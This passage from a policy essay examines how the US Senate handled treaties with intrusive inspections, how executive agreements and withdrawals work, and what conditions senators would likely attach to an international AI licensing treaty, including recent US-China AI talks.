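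The Senate has never voted on the Law of the Sea Convention, but it has consented to several treaties that let foreign officials inspect American factories, laboratories and missile bases. The conditions it set each time are the best guide to what senators would demand in return for accepting a licensing treaty.

### Inspectors in private chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and requires members to destroy any they have. It covers private companies because many ingredients of these weapons have ordinary uses. Manufacturers make plastics from phosgene, which killed thousands of soldiers in the First World War, and ink from thiodiglycol, which can be converted to mustard gas in one step. Chemical companies must declare their production and admit inspectors, as the U.S. Senate's *Senate Executive Report 104-33* explains. The inspectors come from the Organisation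 for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

Most visits are routine inspections of declared plants. The convention also allows challenge inspections, in which one member demands a search of any site in another, declared or not. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop one only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within twelve hours. The inspected government may cover sensitive equipment and negotiate what the inspectors see, but it may not turn them away. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well this power would work.

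OPCW inspectors check a plant and report what they find, but they cannot forbid a company from making a lawful product. The Chemical Weapons Convention is therefore a good precedent for inspecting the Texas data centre, but not for refusing to allow the Californian company's training run.

### Helms, Lott and the White House

American officials negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention under Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush, and Bush's administration signed it in January 1993. President Clinton's officials then argued for ten months about whether it should restrict tear gas. They sent the convention to the Senate in November 1993 but did little to get a vote in 1994, while Democrats still controlled the chamber, according to MIT Technology Review. Jesse Helms took over the Foreign Relations Committee in January 1995. A vote planned for September 1996 fell through after Bob Dole, the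 Republican candidate for president, opposed the convention.

In January 1997 Helms told the Republican majority leader, Trent Lott, that reform of the United Nations and other party priorities should come before the Chemical Weapons Convention. He also wanted to reorganise the State Department. Lippman (1997) reported in the Washington Post that Lott was lukewarm about the convention and inclined to let Helms have his way. Either man could keep it from reaching the Senate floor. But the convention would enter into force on 29 April with or without the United States, and a country that had not ratified by then would have no say in the OPCW's first decisions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Administration, Senate Opposition Draw Battle Lines Over CWC*.

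Clinton agreed a week before the vote to fold two independent foreign policy agencies into the State Department as a concession to Helms. Clinton's negotiators also accepted 28 conditions to win over undecided Republicans. Clinton (1997) announced the last compromises, on search warrants and tear gas, shortly before the vote. Dole then changed his mind and endorsed the convention. Lott voted yes after Clinton promised in a letter to withdraw from it if other members used its provisions on trade and assistance to spread chemical weapons. Helms still voted no, but by then it mattered much more that he was willing to let the Senate vote.

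The chemical industry gave Republicans a commercial reason to agree. Its trade association had helped negotiators design the inspections, and it estimated that staying out of the treaty could cost American companies up to $600 million a year in exports, because members would stop trading some chemicals with non-members. Exclusion would have been worse for the companies than the inconvenience of inspections. AI developers would have no similar reason to support a licensing treaty unless it restricted access to chips or foreign customers for those in countries outside it.

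### The 28 conditions

The conditions are almost as long as the convention itself, according to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*. The convention forbids reservations to its main articles, so the U.S. Senate (1997) mostly gave the president new duties instead of changing U.S. obligations to other members.

Several conditions protect the companies. If an owner refuses entry, federal officials must obtain an administrative warrant for a routine inspection or a criminal warrant, based on probable cause, for a challenge inspection. No sample may go to a laboratory outside the United States. If an OPCW employee leaks an American company's secrets and causes it a loss, the OPCW must waive that person's immunity from lawsuits or settle the matter to the company's satisfaction. Otherwise the United States withholds half its annual contribution.

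The Senate also capped that contribution at $25 million a year, adjusted for inflation and some verification costs, unless Congress approves more. A member that falls too far behind in its payments can lose its vote, unless the reasons are beyond its control. The Senate declared that a refusal by Congress to pay should count as beyond the executive branch's control. Few other governments seem likely to accept that argument.

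The Senate's conditions on future changes to the convention matter most for AI. Any amendment must go back to the Senate, and an American representative must attend every amendment conference and vote. One negative vote defeats an amendment, so this condition keeps the United States from losing its veto because a diplomat was absent. For additions to the lists of controlled chemicals, however, the Senate asked only for a report and consultation. In 2019 members added Novichok nerve agents, which Russian agents had used in England the year before. The change bound the United States without a Senate vote, and hardly anyone objected. Senators have therefore let an international body update a technical list, although no American company wanted to sell the chemicals that were added.

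The Senate declared that the convention served American interests only if all members complied strictly. If the president finds that a violation threatens US national security, the president must seek a challenge inspection and sanctions. If the violation continues for more than a year, the president must ask the Senate whether the United States should stay in the convention.

Helms's side wanted five further conditions, which would have stopped Clinton from ratifying in time or brought the country into conflict with other members. They would have made the United States wait for Russia to ratify, and for countries such as Iran, North Korea and China to do the same. They would also have required high confidence in verification, rewritten articles on trade and assistance, and the rejection of inspectors from certain countries, including China. The Senate removed all five in votes that needed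 only simple majorities.

### The 1998 law and the right to refuse

Congress passed the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* in October 1998, eighteen months after the Senate's vote, and OPCW inspectors did not reach private American plants until 2000. Under the act, an owner may refuse an inspection "for any reason or no reason", and the government must then ask a judge for a warrant. For a routine inspection, the judge must issue the warrant promptly once officials show that the inspection follows the rules. After the warrant is issued, wilfully obstructing the inspection is illegal.

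An FBI agent accompanies every inspection team, but the Environmental Protection Agency and the workplace safety agency may not send anyone. Companies had worried that a visit about chemical weapons would turn into a search for other offences. Inspectors may not see financial, pricing, personnel or research data unless the convention requires it. For the least dangerous categories of chemicals, they may make at most twenty routine visits a year nationwide. A company whose secrets leak can claim compensation from the US government.

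One clause in *Title 22* of the U.S. Code goes much further, letting the president refuse any inspection request that "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The convention gives no member that right, so a president who turned away a challenge inspection would be obeying American law and breaking the treaty. Other governments could also cite the clause to justify turning inspectors away.

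### Nuclear inspectors and the national security exclusion

The United States accepted IAEA inspections of its nuclear sites mainly to set an example. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to open their civilian nuclear sites to inspectors. Germany and Japan feared this would put their industries at a disadvantage, so President Johnson promised in 1967 to open American civilian sites too.

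After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had hidden weapons work close to sites the IAEA was already visiting. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, which requires broader declarations and lets inspectors visit undeclared places. The American version adds a national security exclusion, which lets the United States deny inspectors access to any activity, place or information that it judges to have "direct national security significance".

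The United States alone decides whether to deny inspectors access. Mark Esper, a Pentagon official, told senators that it could do so "anytime, anyplace", the Arms Control Association reported. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004) includes a Congressional Budget Office estimate showing that the burden would be light. The Pentagon planned to exclude all its facilities. The IAEA was visiting four American sites a month, one of them commercial, and would probably add one more commercial site. The committee acknowledged that there was little for inspectors to discover.

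Even so, the protocol took more than ten years to enter into force. The United States signed it in June 1998, but President George W. Bush did not send it to the Senate until May 2002. The committee approved it 19 to 0, and the Senate consented in March 2004 after Bush publicly asked it to. Congress passed the implementing law in December 2006, and the protocol took effect in January 2009. Nobody of importance opposed it in that time. A licensing treaty would face determined opponents at each of these stages, and a ten-year delay would make it useless for a technology that changes within months.

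Other countries could tolerate the exclusion because they already knew the United States had nuclear weapons. Under an AI treaty, American companies would be among the main subjects of inspection. China would want the same exclusion, and each government could then hide the projects that most worried the other.

### New START and its Republican votes

Under New START, the United States and Russia sent their own officials to inspect each other's nuclear bases and settled disputes by consensus. This makes it the closest precedent for the American and Chinese inspectors in the Scher draft, though it hardly involved private companies.

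Republicans bargained mostly over two matters that the treaty barely touched, missile defence and money for nuclear weapons. Jon Kyl of Arizona led the negotiations about money, and the Obama administration eventually promised about $85 billion over ten years to modernise the factories and laboratories that maintain nuclear warheads. Kyl still voted no. Johnny Isakson of Georgia voted yes and said the terms on modernisation and missile defence had settled both disputes, according to the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010).

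The Senate required the president to certify that he intended to replace or modernise bombers, missiles and submarines and to speed up the design of two weapons facilities. He could meet this condition without completing the work, and in 2012 the administration postponed one of the facilities, a plutonium laboratory in New Mexico, for at least five years.

New START's only limit on missile defence was a ban on converting launchers between offensive missiles and interceptors. The Senate required the president to tell Russia that the United States would keep improving its defences and did not regard this as a reason for Russia to withdraw. It also declared that any new limit on missile defence, even one the treaty's joint commission agreed to, would need its consent. Mark Kirk, an Illinois Republican, argued that Russia could still pressure Washington into slowing its defences against Iran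 by threatening to leave. According to the Congressional Record, the Senate conceded part of his point in its resolution by accepting that the United States could not take away Russia's right to withdraw.

Kirk also complained that, at eighteen inspections a year, covering 800 Russian launchers would take more than forty years. This overstates the weakness, since a country that cheats does not know which launchers inspectors will choose. But inspections work only while both sides allow them. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Russia stopped them in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty six months later, blaming Western support for Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026. The Senate's conditions could require a president to consult and report on Russian violations, but they could not get American inspectors back into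 Russia.

### The test ban and the argument over verification

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would have banned all nuclear explosions, with 321 monitoring stations and on-site inspections to catch violators. Opponents said that very small tests could escape detection, and American intelligence could not tell whether Russia was conducting such tests at its Arctic site. Supporters replied that tests too small to detect would have little military value. After the Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, Lott said that thoughtful senators had found it "not verifiable".

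Doubts about verification cannot fully explain the vote on the test ban. In 1997 the Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention even though it had recorded the intelligence agencies' "low level of confidence" that they could monitor it. Lott, Richard Lugar and John McCain voted for that convention and against the test ban.

The two treaties required very different sacrifices from the United States. Congress had already ordered the destruction of the country's chemical stockpile, so the chemical weapons treaty the Senate voted on in 1997 mainly required other countries to do the same. Under the test ban, the United States would have permanently given up a way of checking nuclear weapons it meant to keep. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, told senators that confidence in the arsenal would inevitably decline. The heads of the three weapons laboratories supported the treaty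 if Congress fully funded their work and adopted six safeguards, but they also spoke of "uncharted waters". One safeguard called for the president to consider withdrawing from the treaty if officials could no longer vouch for a critical weapon.

The Senate also had little time to bargain. Democrats had demanded a vote, and Lott, who knew he could win it, offered one within days. The agreement allowed eighteen hours of debate and one amendment from each party leader, so nobody could assemble anything like the 28 conditions. The Arms Control Association reported that by the end 62 senators preferred to postpone the vote, but a few conservatives blocked the delay. More time might have won over some Republicans, though the treaty was nineteen votes short.

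A licensing treaty would resemble the test ban more than the Chemical Weapons Convention. It would restrict something American companies are doing now and that many senators consider vital to national security. A hidden training run could also matter far more than a nuclear test too weak for seismometers to detect.

### What the accepted treaties had in common

All three accepted treaties had influential Republican sponsors. Lugar worked for each, and a Republican president or majority leader helped with two. The test ban won only four Republican votes. New START is the most encouraging example for a Democratic president, because it passed even though the Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, voted against it.

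Equal limits on a rival, a US seat on the treaty body and an exit clause mattered less to the outcome. The Chemical Weapons Convention and New START had all three, but so did the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which the Senate rejected. The Additional Protocol placed much lighter duties on the nuclear powers than on other countries, yet it passed easily because it required so little of Americans. Senators would probably insist on all three terms in a licensing treaty, but including them would not win many votes.

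Industry can help or hurt a treaty's chances. Chemical companies helped win Senate approval of the 1997 convention, and nuclear companies expected little trouble from the protocol. But Wasil and colleagues note that the United States later rejected a proposal for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about proprietary information. AI developers might react more like that proposal's opponents, because an inspector who learns how a company trains its models learns much of what makes the company valuable.

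Three acceptances and one defeat are too few to rank the causes with confidence, but the Senate seems to have been most willing to accept inspections when the treaty required little change to what Americans already planned to do. Supporters of a licensing treaty could find a Republican sponsor, but they could not easily keep costs low for American companies.

### The conditions for a licensing treaty

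Senators would probably adapt the earlier resolutions. The table lists likely conditions, the precedent for each, and how each condition would affect the licensing body's power.

| Condition | Precedent | Effect on the body |
|---|---|---|
| If a company refuses entry, federal officials must get a warrant before inspectors go in. | Chemical Weapons Convention | Small for routine visits, larger for suspected secret runs |
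| Models and training data may not leave the United States for testing. | The ban on exporting chemical samples | Small, if inspectors can test on site |
| The United States withholds half its dues if staff leak company secrets and keep their immunity. | Chemical Weapons Convention | Small |
| The United States pays no more than a fixed sum each year. | Chemical Weapons Convention | Depends on the sum |
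| The president certifies each year that China is complying, and consults the Senate if a violation lasts more than a year. | Chemical Weapons Convention and New START | Small, and useful against cheating |
| The president promises money for American chip factories and defences against hostile AI. | New START | None |
| No lower computing threshold binds the United States without the Senate's consent. | Treaty amendments and missile defence | Severe within a few years |
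| Inspectors may not see research data. | The 1998 implementing law | Severe |
| No Chinese citizen may inspect an American site. | A condition the Senate removed in 1997 | Probably fatal, since China would do the same |
| The president may refuse any inspection, or exempt any project, on national security grounds. | The 1998 law and the Additional Protocol | Severe |
| A refused licence has no effect in the United States unless the president agrees. | None in these treaties | Ends international licensing |

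The ban on seeing research data is harmless in a chemical weapons treaty but could undermine an AI treaty if senators copied it. A chemical inspector can usually check what a plant makes without knowing the company's research plans. A reviewer of a training run needs the code and a description of the data, and a frontier developer could claim that nearly all of this counts as research data. Negotiators would have to protect these secrets in another way, perhaps by letting reviewers work only on computers inside the company's building.

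The national security exemption would weaken an AI treaty more. Frontier developers sell to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, so a president could plausibly exempt almost any large American training run, and China could do the same for its own. A narrower exemption might cover military uses of a finished model but not the training of a new one. Even then, senators who think the next model will decide a war would be hard to persuade.

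The last condition in the table would satisfy Rabkin, because the United States would keep the final say. It would also turn the licensing body into an inspectorate that gives advice. That might still be worth having, because if both presidents had to publish their reasons for overruling a refusal, each government would at least know about the other's dangerous projects. But the body could not stop a run that either government wanted, so supporters could not honestly call the result a licensing treaty.

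A compromise looks most promising on the computing threshold. Under the terms the Senate set for the Additional Protocol, the president must notify Congress before adding certain American sites to the list open to inspectors, and Congress then has sixty days to disapprove by joint resolution. A lower computing threshold could take effect in the same way. Congress could object, but the change would not need the votes of 67 senators every time training became more efficient. A president who supported the lower threshold could veto the resolution, and opponents would then need two-thirds of both houses to block the change. Republican senators might therefore ask for a vote that the president could not veto.

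## Agreements made without a two-thirds vote, and how agreements are undone

A president who could not get 67 Senate votes for a licensing treaty might try to make the same commitment through another form of agreement. Presidents routinely do this. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023) cites an estimate that executive agreements make up more than 90 per cent of all US international agreements. For an AI agreement, the problem is that the forms requiring no vote in Congress also give a president the least power over private companies.

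### Promises that need fewer votes

A congressional-executive agreement rests on an ordinary law, which needs a majority in each house and can be passed before or after the negotiations. Congress approved the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) this way in November 1993, by 234 to 200 in the House and 61 to 38 in the Senate. As a treaty, NAFTA would have failed, because it would have needed 66 of the 99 senators who voted. The United States joined the WHO under a similar law in 1948, which is a closer precedent for an agreement that involves an international body.

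A sole executive agreement needs no vote in Congress, but it must fall within the president's own powers, such as recognising foreign governments and settling financial claims against them. In January 1981 President Carter secured the release of American hostages in Tehran with an agreement that ended American companies' lawsuits against Iran in US courts and sent their claims to an international tribunal in The Hague. The Supreme Court upheld this in *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, partly because Congress had long accepted such settlements.

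That precedent may not extend to AI. It let a president move American companies' disputes to an international body without a vote, but the Court has since suggested that its reasoning covers only a narrow set of cases with a long history, as Mulligan notes. Presidents have no such history of stopping companies from training software. If Congress opposed the agreement, the president's legal position would be weaker still.

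Presidents can also make executive agreements that an earlier treaty authorises. If the Senate consented to a licensing treaty, a later president might use such an agreement to accept lower computing thresholds, unless the Senate had ruled that out in its resolution of consent.

A country that breaks a political commitment faces no legal claim, though it may lose trust or provoke retaliation. Presidents say they can make such commitments on almost any subject without asking Congress. One such commitment was the Helsinki Accords of 1975, in which 35 countries made promises about borders, human rights and economic cooperation.

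### Agreements that Congress never saw

Both treaties and executive agreements have become rarer, so executive agreements have not simply replaced treaties. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) reports that President Clinton sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year, George W. Bush about 12 and Obama about 5. Executive agreements fell from an average of 257 a year under Clinton to 148 under Obama, and the State Department's published series lists 62 for 2022.

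This is partly because officials increasingly make nonbinding agreements. Nobody in the government kept a full list of these, so Bradley and colleagues built their own from public documents, freedom of information requests to more than twenty agencies, and lawsuits against three departments. They collected more than 3,000 and concluded that nonbinding agreements are increasingly the dominant form. Their total is probably too low, because they could count only what agencies had kept and released. It also combines major deals with routine arrangements between agencies, so it is a poor measure of how much important business Congress no longer sees.

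Congress did not see all the binding agreements either. The 1972 Case-Zablocki Act required the State Department to send Congress the text of each executive agreement within 60 days of its entry into force. Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith (2020), in *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements*, showed that official and commercial databases of these agreements were incomplete. Governments sometimes disagree about which agreements are binding. Bradley and colleagues cite a study based on Mexican records that found more than 300 agreements with the US federal government between 2000 and 2021. The State Department reported only 67 to Congress in that period, possibly because American officials regarded many of the others as nonbinding.

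A stricter reporting law took effect in September 2023. Every month, the State Department must send congressional leaders the text of new agreements and explain the legal authority for each. It must also publish most of them within 120 days. For the first time, the reporting duty covers nonbinding agreements, if they are likely to significantly affect foreign policy or if a senior member of either foreign affairs committee has written to the Secretary of State about them.

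The law exempts from reporting any nonbinding agreement made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. An understanding with China about military AI could therefore go unreported if the Pentagon negotiated it, although members of Congress might want to see it more than most other agreements.

### Whether an ordinary law can replace the two-thirds vote

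The Constitution describes only one way to make international agreements, the treaty. Even so, Bruce Ackerman and David Golove argued in 1995 that developments around the Second World War had made the congressional-executive agreement a full alternative, and many scholars agree. Laurence Tribe of Harvard replied that significant agreements still need a two-thirds vote.

John Yoo, the sovereigntist law professor, takes a middle position. He argued in 2001 that an ordinary law is enough for subjects the Constitution assigns to Congress, such as foreign commerce, but that arms control and human rights require a treaty. An AI licensing agreement is hard to classify under this division. Selling access to a chatbot is commerce, but the same model may also be used to plan military operations, and the main reason for limiting it would be the danger it poses.

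Courts have avoided deciding whether such agreements must be treaties. Opponents of NAFTA argued that it should have been a treaty, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2001 that this was a political question, one for Congress and the president to settle.

Arms control offers evidence for both sides. A federal law dating from 1961 forbids the government to accept militarily significant limits on American forces or weapons except by treaty or under further legislation, so Congress has treated an ordinary law as a sufficient alternative to a treaty. In 1972 it passed a joint resolution approving President Nixon's agreement with the Soviet Union to limit offensive missiles for five years while the two countries negotiated a permanent agreement.

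Most other major arms control agreements, however, have been treaties. When senators consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention and several other arms treaties in the 1990s, they declared that they would consider militarily significant limits only as treaties. A declaration by one house cannot repeal the 1961 law, but senators who resented losing the two-thirds vote could vote against the bill meant to replace that vote.

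Opponents could block an AI agreement submitted as an ordinary bill without a majority, because ending Senate debate on such a bill usually takes 60 votes. NAFTA avoided this obstacle because Congress had agreed in advance to a "fast track" procedure that limited debate and forbade amendments. The most recent version expired in 2021 and covered only trade agreements, so supporters of an AI agreement would need Congress to create a new one, which could itself take 60 votes in the Senate.

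In the Senate that meets in January 2027, a united Democratic caucus would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes for an ordinary law and eleven to reach the 67 for a treaty. The law would also need a House majority, but so would a licensing treaty's implementing law, which would need 60 Senate votes as well. Under the congressional-executive route, a single law could both approve the agreement and make unlicensed training illegal, so supporters would need seven fewer senators and avoid a separate vote on the treaty.

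The State Department's considerations for choosing between a treaty and an executive agreement include how far the agreement commits the whole nation, whether it needs new legislation, what the United States has done in similar cases, how quickly it needs the agreement and which form Congress prefers. An agreement to limit the country's leading AI companies would commit the nation heavily, which favours a treaty, but the speed of AI development favours a faster route. Congress's preference would probably decide the matter, since no court is likely to intervene.

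### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran accepted more intrusive inspections and limits on enriching uranium in return for relief from sanctions. President Obama treated the deal as a political commitment. He could carry out most of the American side himself, because the laws that imposed the sanctions also let the president waive them.

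When a House committee asked Secretary of State John Kerry why the administration had not used a treaty, he said that getting one through the Senate had become "physically impossible".

Congress still passed a law that year giving itself time to reject the deal. In September, 58 senators voted to end debate on a resolution of disapproval, two short of the 60 they needed. The 60-vote threshold, which usually obstructs international agreements, therefore blocked the resolution, though Obama would have vetoed it anyway. A treaty would have required 67 supporters in a full Senate, but the deal was a political commitment and survived with 42.

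In March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that a future president could revoke the nuclear deal "with the stroke of a pen". Iran insisted that the deal would be binding. President Trump left it on 8 May 2018 and restored the sanctions, although international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. A year later, Iran began to exceed them. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, compared with the 3.67 per cent the deal had allowed.

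A binding treaty would have given Iran somewhat more protection, as another dispute that year shows. Iran used a 1955 treaty of friendship and commerce, still in force between the two countries, to sue over the restored sanctions at the International Court of Justice. In October 2018 the court ordered the United States to exempt food, medicine and equipment for aircraft safety. The Trump administration announced the same day that it would leave that treaty too, and it did so after the year's notice the treaty required.

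### The Paris Agreement, entered and left twice

The Paris Agreement on climate change, adopted in December 2015, is binding, but each country chooses its own emissions target and has no legal duty to meet it. American negotiators insisted on this because the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had stated in 1992 that binding targets would need the Senate's consent, and nobody expected 67 senators to give it. On the last day of the Paris conference, the Americans had to have "shall" changed to "should" in a provision on rich countries' targets before they could accept the text.

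Obama joined the Paris Agreement in September 2016 without a vote in Congress. Nevitt and Patel (2026) call it a sole executive agreement in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*. The administration, however, relied partly on existing laws that already allowed the government to do what the agreement required, though none expressly authorised a new international agreement. Steven Groves of the Heritage Foundation argued at the time that Paris was a treaty and should be submitted to the Senate.

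Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. But a country could give notice only after the agreement had been in force for three years, and then had to wait another year, so the exit took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after Trump lost the presidential election. President Biden moved to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States became a member again on 19 February 2021, according to 21st Century Chronicle. The second exit was quicker because the three years had already passed. Trump gave notice on 27 January 2025 and it took effect a year later, as the United Nations' *Paris Agreement* (2025) records.

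The exit clause therefore kept the United States in the agreement for more than three years after a president had decided to leave, although no senator had voted to join. The Iran deal had no such clause, and American participation ended at once. But the delay protected less than it seems to, because Trump stopped working towards the American target as soon as he announced the withdrawal in 2017. A long notice period in an AI agreement would protect much more if inspectors could keep visiting data centres until the last day.

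### Leaving a treaty without the Senate

The Constitution specifies how the United States joins a treaty but not who may end one. In 1798 Congress ended four treaties with France by passing a law. In the nineteenth century Congress and the president usually ended treaties together, but in the twentieth presidents increasingly acted alone.

*Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) is the closest the Supreme Court has come to settling whether a president can end a treaty alone. President Carter had given notice that he would end a 1954 defence treaty with Taiwan as part of recognising the government in Beijing. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued to stop him. The Court ordered the case dismissed, but no opinion had a majority. Four justices thought it raised a political question that courts should not decide. Lewis Powell thought the case was premature because the Senate had not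 formally opposed Carter. William Brennan would have ruled for Carter, but only because the president alone decides which foreign governments to recognise.

A later challenge also failed when a federal court in 2002 dismissed a suit by 32 members of Congress over George W. Bush's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

Three views remain on when a president may leave an international agreement without Congress's approval. In Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal*, Sue Biniaz, a former American climate negotiator, and the law professor Jean Galbraith describe the mainstream view that presidents may withdraw from a treaty on their own authority if international law permits the exit and neither the Senate's resolution nor a law restricts it. Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, would require roughly as much approval from Congress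 for leaving an agreement as for joining it. The Justice Department took the opposite position in 2020, advising that Congress could not even require 120 days' warning before the president left the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights over member countries.

Congress has used Koh's approach for one treaty. A law of December 2023 forbids the president to withdraw from NATO unless two-thirds of the senators present approve or Congress passes an act. Marco Rubio, now Trump's Secretary of State, sponsored it with the Democrat Tim Kaine. The law is unconstitutional under the Justice Department's 2020 reasoning, but nobody has tested it. Defying it would create the open conflict with Congress that Powell found missing in 1979, so a court might be more willing to decide.

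Senators could protect a licensing treaty in the same way, by writing a limit on withdrawal into their resolution of ratification. On the mainstream view, that limit would bind the president. But many of the Republicans whose votes supporters need would want withdrawal to be easy.

Congressional-executive agreements are hardly safer from presidential withdrawal. In 2018 the Justice Department concluded that Trump could withdraw from NAFTA without Congress, because the law approving it did not forbid this. Some scholars disagreed, arguing that the Constitution gives Congress control of foreign commerce. Trump negotiated a replacement, which Congress approved, so no court had to decide whether he could withdraw on his own. By contrast, the 1948 law authorizing US membership in the WHO requires a year's notice before withdrawal, and Trump gave that notice when he first tried to leave in 2020.

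### Sixty-six exits and the way back

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the government to withdraw from 66 international organisations and agreements. The most important was the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty on which the Paris Agreement and the Kyoto Protocol depend. The Senate had consented to it by voice vote, without opposition.

For UN bodies, the order defined withdrawal as ceasing to take part in them or fund them, as far as the law allows. That is different from formally leaving a treaty, so it was unclear whether the United States would do so. The administration removed the doubt on 27 February by giving formal notice to the United Nations (2026). The exit takes effect on 27 February 2027 and will make the United States the first country to leave the convention.

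A lawsuit over the withdrawal would be unlikely to succeed. Schonhardt (2026), in *Trump erased the Senate's 1992 vote on a climate treaty*, explains that a plaintiff would first have to show a specific injury from the withdrawal, which is difficult because the convention does not require the United States to cut emissions by any particular amount. Curtis Bradley told her that even if someone could sue, he expected the courts to call the dispute a political question or side with Trump.

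Lawyers disagree more about how a later president could rejoin the convention. Biniaz and Galbraith argue that the Senate's 1992 consent stands unless the Senate repeals it, so a president could rejoin without another vote. Nevitt and Patel find this persuasive because nothing in the 1992 resolution limits the consent to a single period of membership. Michael Gerrard of Columbia University points out that no court has decided whether a withdrawal cancels the Senate's consent. If the consent survives, a president who took office in January 2029 could return the United States to the convention after 90 days and to the Paris Agreement 30 days later.

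Republicans have tried to block that path. On 28 January 2026 a senator introduced the No Climate Treaties Act, which would require the Senate's consent before the United States enters or re-enters any international climate agreement. AIP's *No Climate Treaties Act of 2026* (2026) lists 23 Republican co-sponsors and no Democrats. The bill has little chance of becoming law soon, because it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January and the next Senate will have a Democratic majority.

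The dispute matters for AI because a Senate that consented to a licensing treaty might also be authorising every later president to rejoin it. A Republican president could withdraw in 2029 and a Democrat could rejoin in 2033, relying on the original vote. Supporters would welcome this because they would need 67 votes only once. Opponents could prevent it by adding a sentence to the resolution saying that the Senate's consent ends if the United States withdraws. China might not mind that sentence, since the United States could withdraw again even if it were able to rejoin in 90 days.

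### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The United States has already signed one binding agreement on AI, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. It adopted the convention in May 2024, and the Biden administration signed it on 5 September, the first day it was open for signature.

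The convention requires far less than a licensing treaty would, and it gives no international body the power to refuse a company's project. Governments must ensure that their own use of AI respects human rights. For private companies, they can either apply the convention's rules or address the risks in some other way. The convention does not cover national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect national security.

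The text leaves open how the United States might join, since a country can do so by ratification, acceptance or approval. In 2013 the Obama administration used acceptance to join the Minamata Convention on mercury without a Senate vote, arguing that it could comply under existing law. A future president might make the same argument for the AI convention, because its duties are so flexible. The argument would not work for a licensing agreement, since no federal law makes it illegal to train a model without a licence.

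Biden left office without joining the convention, and Trump is unlikely to join it. The Chinese news site Huanqiu (2026) reports that on 28 September 2026 his administration notified the Council of Europe that the United States would leave the organisation's anti-corruption group, which it had joined in 2000.

### The channel with China and the Shenzhen talks

The United States and China have so far made only political commitments about AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington for three days. On 26 September both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents (ABC News,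 *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

The United States and China agreed to the dialogue in separate statements, and China's was one page long. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a model, Beijing could decide that the event did not justify using the channel.

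This vagueness may not matter much for a communication channel. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 with a short memorandum and no Senate vote, and kept it throughout the Cold War because both wanted to be able to talk in a crisis. A limit on training runs is different, since each government could gain by secretly breaking it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. The US government said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side had explained how this would work. Voice of America (November 2026), in "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...", found no mention of the agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Biden and Xi's November 2024 promise was narrower, covering only the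 decision to use nuclear weapons. But the new promise is easy to reinterpret without a text, because "involved" could mean that an officer chooses each target or only that an officer switched the system on.

### What a partner can infer from each form

A government negotiating an AI agreement with the United States would have to assume that the next president could leave it, whatever its form. The table is based on the assumption that every Democrat in the 2027 Senate supports the agreement.

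| Form | Votes needed in 2027 | How a president could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 67 senators, including 11 Republicans, and usually an implementing law | Probably alone, after any notice the treaty requires |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Usually 60 senators, including 4 Republicans, and a House majority | Probably alone, unless the law forbids it |
| Sole executive agreement | None | Alone, after any notice the agreement requires |
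| Political commitment | None | Alone and at once |

The forms differ more in what they reveal about American support. A political commitment shows Beijing what the current president wants. Sixty-seven votes for a treaty would show that at least eleven Republicans wanted it too, and a Republican president who withdrew from it would have to overrule members of his own party. Hathaway's *Nonbinding International Agreements* lists this kind of signal among the reasons for choosing a binding agreement, along with the harm to a country's reputation from breaking one and the chance to enforce it in domestic courts.

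Treaties have also tended to last longer. The United States left the Iran deal after less than three years, but it stayed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty for 30 and gave notice to leave the climate convention only after 33. The Senate's consent may not be the reason, because presidents choose the treaty route when an agreement already has broad support, and the climate convention required little. Senators' support can also fade. No senator was recorded as opposing the climate convention in 1992, yet Trump is now withdrawing from it.

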